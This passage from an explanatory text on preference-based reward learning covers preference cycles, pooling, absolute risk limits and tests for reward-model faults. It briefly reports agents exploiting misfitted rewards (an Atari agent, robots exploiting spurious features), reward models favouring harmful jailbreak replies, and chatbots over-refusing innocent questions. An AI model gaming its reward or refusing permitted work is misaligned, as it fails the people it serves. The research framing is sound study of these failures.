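The test of this idea used simulated people and an agent on a grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the simulated people sometimes assumed the wrong share. The table gives the trained agent's average return.

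| Share of random moves assumed | Actual share 0% | Actual share 10% | Actual share 30% | Actual share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. For the clumsier agents, people who assumed perfect driving rewarded routes close to the cliffs, and the agents often fell off. But when the agent made 10% of its moves at random, the belief that it made none led to a return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for the accurate belief.

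## What happens when no single reward fits the preferences?

So far, the person's answers have mostly come from some reward function, even when the learner could not recover it. But some preferences don't fit any reward function. The algorithm still gives every option a number and the agent acts on those numbers, so the agent will ignore or contradict part of what the person said.

### Cycles

Suppose a person compares flats by rent, size and location, and prefers whichever of two flats is better on at least two of these. She has three flats to choose from:

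| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Size | B | C | A |
| Location | C | A | B |

Suppose a renter comparing two apartments prefers the one that is better on at least two of rent, size and location. A beats B on rent and location, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on size and location. No reward can match all three preferences, because they form a cycle: A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also explains cycles in human preferences as the result of different attributes deciding different comparisons.

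If she answers each question once, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three flats have the same reward. The fitted model then predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although she would give the same three answers every time. Because the rewards are equal, the agent's choice of flat will depend on arbitrary details of its training.

The tie breaks as soon as one question comes up more often than the others. If she answers one of them twice and the other two once, the fitted rewards are 0.42, 0 and −0.42, in this order:

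| Question she answers twice | Highest reward | Middle | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | C | B |
| B or C? | B | A | C |
| C or A? | C | B | A |

Her preferences are the same in every row. If she answers the repeated question ten times, the order stays the same but the rewards spread out to 1.24, 0 and −1.24.

Three flatmates produce the same cycle if each cares about only one of the features and they decide by majority vote. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward can agree with every majority preference exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. If there is no cycle and no tied vote, the majority preferences form a ranking, and each option's position in it can serve as its reward. (Pukdee and colleagues' condition is stricter,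 because it requires the model to reproduce the win rates as well.)

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of options grows, if at least three people rank the options partly at random. Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Thirty options contain ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is 44% or more. With 300 options it is at least 99.7%. The theorem extends this to a model in which some rankings are more likely than others. In the same setting, the chance that any one option beats all the others by majority vote shrinks towards zero as options are added.

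These results depend on the assumed randomness. Nearly everyone prefers a good answer to gibberish, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how common cycles are in real data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes cyclic patterns as "often present in heterogeneous human feedback", but supports this by citing a 1969 psychology paper and a 2024 paper on game-based training, not by counting cycles. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the logical point that a single reward cannot represent a cycle.

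*Beyond Arrow* (2026) counts cycles among measurements of language models. It treats three measurements at a time, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, as voters who choose between models. It checks every set of three models against every set of three from six measurements, and finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a well-known multiple-choice test. This shows that pooled criteria can easily produce a cycle somewhere, but it is still unclear how often human comparisons do.

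Anyone counting cycles in human answers would also have to allow for mistakes. Suppose someone's true ranking is A, B, C, and she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If she compares each pair once, her answers will form a cycle 9% of the time.

### Options a person declines to rank

A patient is choosing between two treatments. The first would give her two more years with frequent pain, and the second would give her one year without pain. She says she can't rank them. The doctor then offers a version of the first treatment that adds a month of life with no extra pain. She prefers this to the original, but still can't rank it against the second treatment.

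If the two original treatments were equally good to her, an extra month should have made her prefer the improved one to the pain-free year. So declining to rank two options can be different from calling them equal, and a reward that gives each option a single number cannot represent her preferences. Equal rewards for the original treatments would rank the improved one above the pain-free year, and unequal rewards would rank one original treatment above the other, but she declined to make either ranking.

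A common way to handle such answers is to record them as ties. With one comparison of each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the improved treatment 0.76, the pain-free year 0 and the original treatment −0.76. An agent using these rewards would choose the improved treatment over the pain-free year, and the pain-free year over the original treatment, although the patient declined to make either choice. Christiano and colleagues instead left unranked pairs out of the data, but the reward model still ranks them.

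Drago and colleagues show that a faithful numerical representation would need to give each option several numbers, and rank one option above another only if none of its numbers is lower and at least one is higher. Two numbers are enough for the patient, such as one for length of life and one for comfort. The improved treatment ranks above the original because it offers a longer life with equal comfort. Both treatments offer a longer life than the pain-free year but less comfort, so neither ranks above or below it.

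In general, the minimum is the smallest number of complete rankings that agree with each other on exactly the pairs the person ranked. For the patient, one ranking puts the pain-free year above both versions of the long treatment, and the other puts it below both. They agree only that the improved version beats the original. Drago and colleagues prove that finding this minimum is computationally hard for large sets of options. They also give a fast method that may use more numbers than necessary, but never more than the number of options in the largest group in which the person has ranked no pair.

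They describe unranked pairs as common in human feedback and surprisingly neglected, but they don't measure how common they are. Someone may also decline to rank a pair for ordinary reasons, such as tiredness or not knowing what the pain would be like. She may then have a ranking she hasn't worked out yet, and a fitted reward could be a reasonable guess at it.

### Pooling people and circumstances

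Each flatmate had a consistent ranking, and the cycle appeared only when they voted. Reward models nearly always pool answers this way, and who gave each answer is part of the hidden context.

*Distributional Preference Learning* works out what the Bradley–Terry fit does with such data. If every pair of options comes up equally often, the fitted reward ranks the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins a comparison:

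Borda count of A = Σ P(A beats X) / number of options

The sum includes every option X, and A counts as beating itself with probability 1/2. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks another candidate below them. Both scores rank the options in the same order.

This happens because, when the loss is minimized without a penalty on large rewards, the model predicts as many wins for each option as that option had in the data. A higher reward gives an option a better chance against every rival and therefore more predicted wins, so the option with the higher reward must be the one that won more often. In the flats example, each flat won once when she answered every question once, so the rewards were equal. Repeating the question about A and B gave A an extra win and B an extra loss.

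The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American universities. Developers ask users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while for the other 20% it is worth 20. Its average value is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so including it does more good than harm. But the comparisons don't record that the minority has far more at stake. Including the information loses 80% of them, so its fitted reward is ln 4, or 1.39, lower than the reward for leaving it out.

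Here the majority got its way, but that isn't guaranteed either. The paper's proofs include a case with three options and, in effect, three groups of people:

| Share of people | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 | A, B, C |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 | B, C, A |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 90%. The Borda counts are

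A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57

B: (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60

C: (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.33

A is most people's first choice and beats each of the others in a majority vote. It also has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C. But B gets the highest reward because it does well against C. Without a penalty, the fitted model predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A. If the developers had left C out, A would have received the highest reward. The agent's choice between A and B therefore depends on whether the data included a third option that the agent would never choose.

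People can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% group falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's win rate against C drops from 90% to 30%, and its Borda count drops to 0.40. C's Borda count rises to 0.53, and A comes first with 0.57.

No algorithm can always tell which option has the higher average value from comparisons alone. Suppose an option is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, and the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. The option's average value is 1, so it is better. If the values are 1 and −3 instead, its average is −1, so it is worse. In both cases half the answers favour the option, so the data are identical.

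Pooling is sometimes harmless. The paper proves that the fitted order matches the order of average values when hidden context affects every option's value independently and in the same way, as ordinary random noise would. It also notes that giving extra weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous, so ignoring intensity may sometimes be good.

The researchers also tested what happens when a reward model learns from a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. In the original data, published by Anthropic, a reward model could predict from the user's request which standard had been used, so the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard. They then trained three reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

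| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Picks the reply people found more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed model preferred the harmful reply in a quarter of the pairs, because such replies are often more helpful in a narrow sense. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the result shows what hidden context can do but not how common it is in ordinary datasets. They propose fitting a range of scores to each reply to reveal this kind of disagreement.

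A single judge can also switch between orderings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies how language models choose when they must pick one of two items. Repeated questions can produce cycles, and the paper argues that these may come from a mix of orderings, each consistent on its own. In its example, a model sometimes ranks the items A, B, C and sometimes B, C, A. If the model is equally likely to use either ordering for each answer, asking once about each pair will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The paper's method recovers both orderings from the mixed answers. A person whose priorities change between weekdays and weekends could produce cycles in the same way, but these results are about language models.

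### Absolute limits

Some people think certain risks are unacceptable however large the benefit. Suppose a chemical plant can run a slow process that makes 10 tonnes a day with no chance of a toxic leak, or a fast process that makes 20 tonnes a day but has a small chance p of a leak. The operator refuses the fast process no matter how small p is.

Give each tonne a reward of 1 and a leak a reward of −L. The agent chooses the fast process when

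20(1 − p) − pL > 10, which means p < 10/(20 + L)

If L is a million, the agent accepts any risk below about one in 100,000. Increasing L lowers this threshold, but no finite L brings it to zero.

Colaço Carr and colleagues give a general version of this preference, which ranks any policy with no chance of the unacceptable event above any policy with some chance of it. Among policies with no chance of the event, the one with the higher average value is better. Among the rest, only the chance of the event matters, and a smaller chance is better. Unlike an infinite penalty, this rule can still rank a careful policy above a reckless one when every policy carries some risk.

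The preference breaks two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Their fourth condition requires some mixture of 20 safe tonnes and a leak to be as good as 10 safe tonnes. But the mixture is better when the chance of a leak is zero and worse whenever it is above zero. The preference also breaks independence. The operator prefers 20 safe tonnes to 10, but if both options had the same 1% chance of a leak, she would be indifferent, because only the leak would matter to her. Since the theorem's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, no reward function can express her preferences over all lotteries.

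An agent can still behave optimally by a person's preferences even when no single reward fits them. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove this in a framework called the Direct Preference Process. It consists of an agent's observations and actions, a fixed number of steps, and an environment that may respond to the whole history so far. It replaces the reward with a preference relation between lotteries over trajectories. A policy is optimal if, at every point the agent could reach, no other policy leads to a better lottery from there.

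Their theorem says that an optimal policy exists if the preferences are complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency is a weaker form of independence. It requires that if B is at least as good as A, and each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions, the mixture with B is at least as good as the mixture with A. Mixing can turn a strict preference into indifference, as the 1% leak did, but it cannot reverse the preference.

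The proof works backwards from the last step. There are finitely many actions at that step, so one of them leads to a lottery at least as good as all the others, and the policy picks it. At the step before, each action leads to a mixture of situations in which the policy already does as well as possible. Consistency means that improving the lottery in one of these situations can't make the mixture worse, so the policy can again pick the action with the best mixture. Repeating this back to the first step gives an optimal policy.

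Without consistency, complete and transitive preferences do not guarantee that some policy is optimal at every point. In one counterexample, chance decides what the agent observes after its first action. At the start, the person wants the agent to press a button as rarely as possible, but after one of the possible observations, she wants it to press the button as often as possible. The best policy from the start avoids the button after that observation, while the best policy from that point on presses it, so no policy is optimal at both points.

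A related rule compares policies on one average first and uses a second average only to break ties. Joppen and Fürnkranz's algorithm that puts deaths first and wellbeing second works similarly. This kind of preference satisfies independence but not the fourth condition, so it too has an optimal policy, but no reward function can express it.

The theorem assumes that the preferences over lotteries are already known, so it doesn't show how an agent could learn them from comparisons. In a particular plant, a finite reward may still be good enough. If the fast process leaks one day in 1,000, any L above 9,980 makes the agent choose the slow one. But ordinary fitting can't find that number, just as it couldn't find the right penalty for death in the medical example.

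### Correcting a mistake or overriding a value

An agent has to choose something, so a consistent approximation of inconsistent preferences may still be useful. It may even improve on the person's answers. For example, if someone's true ranking is A, B, C and she answers incorrectly 10% of the time, fitting a reward to many repeated answers recovers her ranking despite the errors.

There is also a classic argument that a stable cycle is itself a mistake. The flat-hunter would pay a small fee to exchange B for A, then another to exchange A for C, and a third to exchange C for B. She would end up with the flat she started with and less money.

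When a reward contradicts a person's answer, the contradiction may be a correction or an override. One way to tell is to ask whether she would give up the answer once she understood the conflict. Baron and Hershey's students, for example, agreed that outcomes should not affect their ratings of a decision, so removing that influence would correct their answers by their own standard. Such agreement is imperfect evidence, because people may give in to pressure from the person asking.

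If the flat-hunter sees her three answers together, she may decide that location matters most and choose the ranking C, A, B herself. But even if she agrees that one of her answers must be wrong, fitting a reward to them can't identify which one. The fitted order came from how often each question appeared, which she would hardly accept as a reason for choosing a flat.

The doctor can check whether more information about the pain leads the patient to rank the treatments. If she understands both treatments and still declines to rank them, a reward that ranks them adds a preference she doesn't have.

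When a reward model pools different people's answers, there may be no mistake to correct. Everyone in the three-group example was consistent, and the fit selected B by a rule that none of them had agreed to. Whose preferences should prevail is a question of fairness among the groups.

The plant operator can consider smaller and smaller risks of a leak. If she accepts the fast process once the chance of a leak is one in a billion, she was willing to trade some safety for speed after all, and a large finite L can represent her preference. If she understands what she gives up by using the slow process and still refuses the fast one at every level of risk, an agent that accepts any risk below one in 100,000 is overriding her.

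## How can the added information be detected?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the option people chose. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for healthy, unchanged and dead match the person's ranking perfectly, as do rewards of 1, 0 and −1,000, but only the first set would make an agent give the treatment that cures nine patients in ten. The loss on held-out comparisons also depends on the gaps between scores, but when the answers are unanimous, wider gaps always lower it, so it can't show which gaps are right.

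### Why high accuracy isn't enough

The gaps between scores matter even for a language model that picks among outcomes that are certain, because they affect how fast it learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the replies the language model is likely to write. The minimum time for a given improvement grows as the variance of those scores shrinks, rising tenfold if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000. A language model can therefore improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a less accurate one whose scores are further apart.

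Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the final policy. They trained ten reward models on comparisons with different shares of the answers reversed. Each model served as the true standard for policies optimised on the other nine. Across these pairings, the rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to policies of very different quality. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so errors in the gaps between scores can't explain why its correlation is below 1. Which pairs a model gets wrong also matters. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that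 high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee a well-behaved policy.

The errors that matter most may involve behaviour that the data rarely contain. In a summary of their paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error on a reward model's training distribution guarantees that the best policy for the learned reward is also good by the true one. They measure this error as a fraction of the true reward's range. If the data include every possible step, a small enough error always suffices, but the threshold shrinks with the probability of the rarest step. If that step makes up one millionth of the data, and we want to lose less than 10% of the difference between the best and worst policies, their guarantee needs an average error below about 0.00000007.

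With a fixed ε, the guarantee can fail for every possible dataset. One example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in many styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are 100 such styles, at least one makes up no more than 1% of the data, whatever data the developers collect. A reward model can score that style far too highly and still have an average error of about 1%, and training then steers the chatbot towards harmful answers in that style.

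Fluri and colleagues' worst-case result shows that such a reward model can exist, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one. They leave open how many real failures have this cause.

### Comparing rewards that fit about equally well

A more direct test is to look for other rewards that fit the comparisons and see whether they lead to different decisions. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) defines a Rashomon set as the collection of models whose loss is within a chosen distance of the best model's, and points out that these models can perform almost equally well and still disagree about particular cases. For reward models, the test is to collect such a set, find the best policy for each reward in it, and flag every decision on which the policies differ.

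Suppose a commuter's motorway is clear three days in four. She compares recordings of her roads, and prefers the clear motorway to the back road in 15 of 20 comparisons and the back road to the jam in 18 of 20. The table shows the best Bradley–Terry fit and another fit close to it, with the jam's reward set to zero.

| | Best fit | Nearby fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between clear motorway and back road | 1.10 | 0.70 |
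| Gap between back road and jam | 2.20 | 2.50 |
| Average loss per comparison | 0.444 | 0.454 |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Expected reward of the motorway | 2.47 | 2.40 |
| Reward of the back road | 2.20 | 2.50 |
| Agent's choice | Motorway | Back road |

The nearby fit's total loss is only 0.4 higher, and a conventional statistical test would reject it only if the difference reached about 3. The data therefore don't determine which road the agent should take, so the test flags the decision. If the motorway were clear nine days in ten, both rewards would favour it and the decision would not be flagged.

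With a hundred times as many answers in the same proportions, the difference in total loss would be about 39, enough to reject the nearby fit if the Bradley–Terry formula is correct. More data would not help if the commuter always gave the same answers.

For a large neural network, nobody can list the whole set of models that fit the data about equally well. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* cites an algorithm that does this for small decision trees. A practical substitute is to train several networks that differ only in their random starting points. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a language model from scratch and turned each into five reward models, making 25 in total. They repeated this for three model sizes and three tasks. On summaries and helpful replies, the 25 models had similar accuracy, with a standard deviation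 of at most 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models built on different copies each picked the best of 16 replies, their picks differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning on one of the reward models increased the disagreement.

This substitute takes a lot of computation, since the most varied reward models came from repeating the language model's entire initial training. It can also miss an assumption that every network shares. If all 25 fits used the same penalty on large rewards, they might all place "unchanged" halfway between healthy and dead, and their agreement would not be evidence of the patient's attitude to risk. To detect this kind of added information, a developer has to search deliberately for rewards with different spacing. Eisenstein and colleagues found similar shared errors in practice. When they optimised for helpfulness, for example, the assistant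 overused formulaic answer formats, even when they combined several reward models.

### Refitting under another preference model

A developer can also keep the same answers and change the formula that turns them into numbers. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) fits preference data in two ways, once assuming Bradley–Terry noise in the answers and once assuming none. If the resulting policies differ, the choice of policy depends on an assumption about how people answer.

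For the commuter's 40 answers, Bradley–Terry puts the back road 67% of the way from the jam to the clear motorway. Allowing for 10% random answers moves it to 69%, and using the normal curve moves it to 66%. These three formulas lead to different choices only if the motorway is clear on about 66% to 69% of days. At the actual 75%, all three favour the motorway, but the nearby fit in the table favours the back road. So the formulas can agree even when the data aren't enough to decide between the two roads.

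Changing the assumption about what the person is judging can make a bigger difference. Suppose a driver prefers a quick trip by the shortcut to the safe route, and the safe route to a trip on which the shortcut gets her stuck. A learner that assumes partial return can fit both answers. If the reward gaps between the three trips are equal, it chooses the safe route when the shortcut works one time in five. A learner that assumes regret must give both shortcut trips the same score, so her two answers cancel out and the fitted reward makes the two routes equally good. The regret model then gives each answer a probability of only 50%, and this poor fit suggests that she was ranking outcomes rather than decisions.

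Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted the same answers under two preference models and scored the resulting policies. One experiment compared regret with change in expected return in a task involving chance. They could tell which policy was better because they knew the true reward, whereas a developer who doesn't know it learns only that the policies differ.

Refitting needs no new answers from people. It mainly takes computing time, especially for regret. But every formula on the list may be wrong in the same way, for instance by treating disagreement between two groups of people as one person's uncertainty.

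### Revealing the odds and asking again

Experimenters can test whether luck influenced an answer by giving people the missing information and repeating the question. They would show a person a recording of each route, ask which she prefers, tell her how often each result occurs, and ask again. They would then measure the share of people who reverse their answer.

Some reversals come from ordinary mistakes. If people answer incorrectly 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, 18% will change their answer on a second try even if they learn nothing new. A control group should therefore answer twice without hearing the odds. Only reversals beyond the control group's rate count as an effect of the information.

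People may also change their answers because the experimenters seem to expect it. To test for this, another group could compare the safe route with a different shortcut that actually works nine times in ten. Hearing those odds gives people little reason to give up the shortcut. If many switch anyway, the announcement itself is affecting their answers.

A reversal shows that the first answer was not a reliable judgement of the policy, but not whether the person learned something new, answered a different question the second time, or had put too much weight on one lucky result. If there are no reversals, she may be ignoring the odds, or she may value a quick arrival so highly that a one-in-five chance is worth taking.

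The test at least doubles the number of answers needed, and it requires knowing the odds of each outcome. In a simulator, experimenters can estimate those odds by repeating a decision hundreds of times and counting the results. But when business advice happens to work, nobody may know how often it would have failed.

### Can a system tell bias from values by watching?

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that it can be impossible to infer people's biases only from what they already do, though this would be easier than asking them questions. In their model, a user repeatedly picks from several options, each with its own fixed chance of success. She doesn't know these chances and learns them from the results. An observer sees which options she picks but not how they turn out.

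A biased user misperceives some results. Suppose she registers a success correctly with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that succeeds with probability μ then appears to her to succeed with probability

perceived success rate = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a user overlooks half of all successes. If two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, they appear to her to succeed 40% and 20% of the time. An unbiased user whose options actually succeed 40% and 20% of the time sees successes at the same rates. If both users start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, any given sequence of choices is as likely from one as from the other. In simulations, two machine-learning classifiers and the best possible decision rule all identified the biased user correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

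This result shows only that an observer can confuse a bias with the user's circumstances, rather than with her goals. It also depends on the observer not seeing the outcomes. A simulated observer who did see them could eventually tell the users apart. This is a reason to record which trips the driver has seen and how they ended, as well as which route she chose.

Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias, in which the more a user trusts an option, the more likely she is to dismiss its failures. To detect it, they propose making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user soon abandons the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two types almost completely. A gentler version, which interferes only when the user picks the option herself, took 27 rounds but forced fewer failures on an unbiased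 user, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1.

Forced failures don't expose the bias of the user who overlooks half of her successes, because she perceives failures correctly. It is still unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone. All the main results come from simulated users, and Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real ones. They also say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Telling a driver the true odds is a milder intervention and doesn't deceive her.

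### Fitting a range of scores

Hidden context can leave a trace in the comparisons themselves, as disagreement that the options' visible features don't explain. *Distributional Preference Learning* looks for it by giving each option a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the distribution is a normal curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that the algorithm fits for each option. The model's prediction for a comparison is then

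P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A second version, called categorical, divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and gives each option a probability for every score. Both versions learn from ordinary comparisons.

To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers calculate how much of the variation in scores lies between options and how much lies within them:

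r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within an option)

An r² of 1 means that the visible features account for all the variation. When r² is lower, the method attributes the remaining share, 1 − r², to hidden context.

The first test of this method used an artificial problem in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at the number itself. For options of 0.8 or more, half the people valued them at twice the number and the other half at zero. The fitted distributions were wide only for the options that people valued differently.

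They then applied it to the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements of chatbot replies.

| Training data | r², normal curve | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the lowest r² to the mixed data, although neither had access to the standard used for each answer. To test whether the method located the conflict in individual replies, the researchers scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises replies with a wide range. With the categorical version, this reduced the share of jailbreak tests in which the model scored the harmful reply higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

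The table also shows why r² has no natural cutoff. On the same helpfulness data, one version gives 0.89 and the other 0.63, so a developer can compare datasets only within one version. A low value doesn't identify the hidden context. It could be two kinds of instruction, two groups of people or carelessness, because the method also counts random mistakes as hidden context. The researchers recommend reading the options with the widest distributions to identify the cause.

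A high r² also does not mean that the gaps between rewards are right. If everyone always prefers healthy to unchanged and unchanged to dead, there is no disagreement to explain, and r² can be close to 1 whatever the reward for death. Fitting the distributions takes little more effort than fitting an ordinary reward model, but it can detect hidden context only when that context makes answers conflict.

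### Training a new agent on the finished reward

Faults in a reward model can stay hidden while an agent trains alongside it. When the agent finds behaviour that the model overrates, people may compare recordings of that behaviour and correct the score. To test the finished reward model by itself, a developer can freeze it and train a new agent from scratch. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports an early example from an Atari game, in which the new agent's score from the reward model kept rising during training while its actual game score fell sharply.

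In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied what makes such failures worse. Their first task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They generated comparisons from a known reward with Bradley–Terry noise and varied how long the original agent trained while the reward model was learning. With longer training, the original agent performed better, but new agents trained on its reward model performed worse. Recordings from the longer runs showed mostly good running, so McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned too little about the poor movements that every new agent starts with.

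McKinney and colleagues' second task has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely went into the outer room, so the comparisons contained little information about it. In some runs, the reward model assigned that room a high reward by accident. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, and some of those earned almost no reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

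The test requires a full extra training run, or several, because results vary between runs. It also requires a separate way to judge the new agent, such as a true score or human evaluation. A failed test exposes rewards that nobody's comparisons supported, but a passed test is less informative. A new medical agent could learn exactly the same trade-off between cure and death as the old one, so the two would agree even if that trade-off suited the patient badly.

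It takes less work to keep the trained agent and score its behaviour with a second reward model. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) does this for chatbots trained on Anthropic's data. Chatbots trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while the second penalised them. The disagreement shows that at least one reward model is wrong, but a person still has to read the replies to see which.

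### Changing features that should not matter

When a new agent fails, the reward may depend on something that only coincided with success in the recordings, such as the bridge that every clear drive happened to cross. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested for this on three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each task, they generated 52,326 comparisons from a known reward, then trained one agent on the reward fitted to those comparisons and another on the known reward.

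| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with fitted reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the fitted reward gave the worse agent a higher total, so the fault was in the reward and not in the training algorithm. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun because fast movement was slightly correlated with success in the recordings. In the feeding task, the spoon approached from the front in nearly every recording. The reward model learned that moving further in that direction was always better, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

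To find the cause, Tien and colleagues calculated how the reward responded to each feature and retrained the model without features that should not matter. Removing joint angles and speeds greatly improved the reaching robot, but removing features didn't fix the feeding robot. Its distance to the mouth does matter, and the model had learned the wrong relationship between that distance and the reward.

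Withholding a feature that does matter was even more harmful. When the reward model's input left out the food on the spoon, feeding success dropped from 97.3% to 4.0%. An agent with the same restricted view but the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time. The robot could therefore do the task without seeing the food, but the reward model could not learn what the comparisons were based on without that information.

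Noisy answers also led to worse policies than noiseless ones, even when the noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula. In theory, that kind of noise helps a learner recover the gaps, but the proof assumes unlimited data covering every step. Accuracy did not reveal the problem either, since some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure reward confusion. Testing for it requires recordings in which only the suspect feature changes, which are easy to make in a simulator but harder to get elsewhere. Somebody also has to decide which features should not matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, partly automate this for robots that learn from demonstrations. Their method uses the variation in a person's demonstrations to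 detect which features she didn't control carefully, such as how close a cup of coffee passes to somebody. A language model estimates from the task description which features are irrelevant, and the method assumes that their rewards are close to zero. If the language model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, this assumption adds information that the person never gave.

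## Can better questions and allowance for uncertainty limit the bias?

When a test shows that a decision depends on something nobody stated, a developer can ask the person about it directly. For the medical agent, the missing number is d, the penalty for death on a scale where a cure is worth 1 and staying unchanged is worth 0.

### The standard gamble

Health economists measure numbers like d with the standard gamble, the same procedure that fixed the back road's place between a jam and a clear motorway. An interviewer offers the patient a choice between staying as she is and a treatment that either cures or kills her. If she is indifferent when the treatment cures 99% of patients and kills 1%, the two options are worth the same to her:

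0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × d = 0

so d = 99.

One weakness of the method is that d changes very quickly near certainty. If the patient had said 98%, d would be 49, and at 99.5% it would be 199. Few people can tell by introspection whether they would accept a risk of 1% but not one of 2%.

The calculation also assumes that she weighs each outcome by its actual probability. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to give extra weight to small probabilities and to outcomes that are certain. If the patient reacts to a 1% risk of death as if it were 3%, her indifference means that 0.97 = 0.03 × d, so d is about 32. The interviewer hears the same answer whether she treats the risk as 1% or 3%, and that answer doesn't show whether her reaction to small risks is a mistake or part of what she wants.

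The method is also slow. Each outcome between the best and the worst needs its own series of questions, which is manageable for a few states of health but not for the thousands of situations a robot may meet.

### Learning from decisions made under uncertainty

People may also choose differently when they read about odds than when they have lived with them, which psychologists call the description–experience gap. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, avoid this problem by studying decisions that people make anyway. Their main example is an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability of a heart attack given the evidence she has. Treating a healthy patient costs c, and failing to treat a heart attack costs 1 − c. Then

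expected cost of treating = (1 − q) × c

expected cost of not treating = q × (1 − c)

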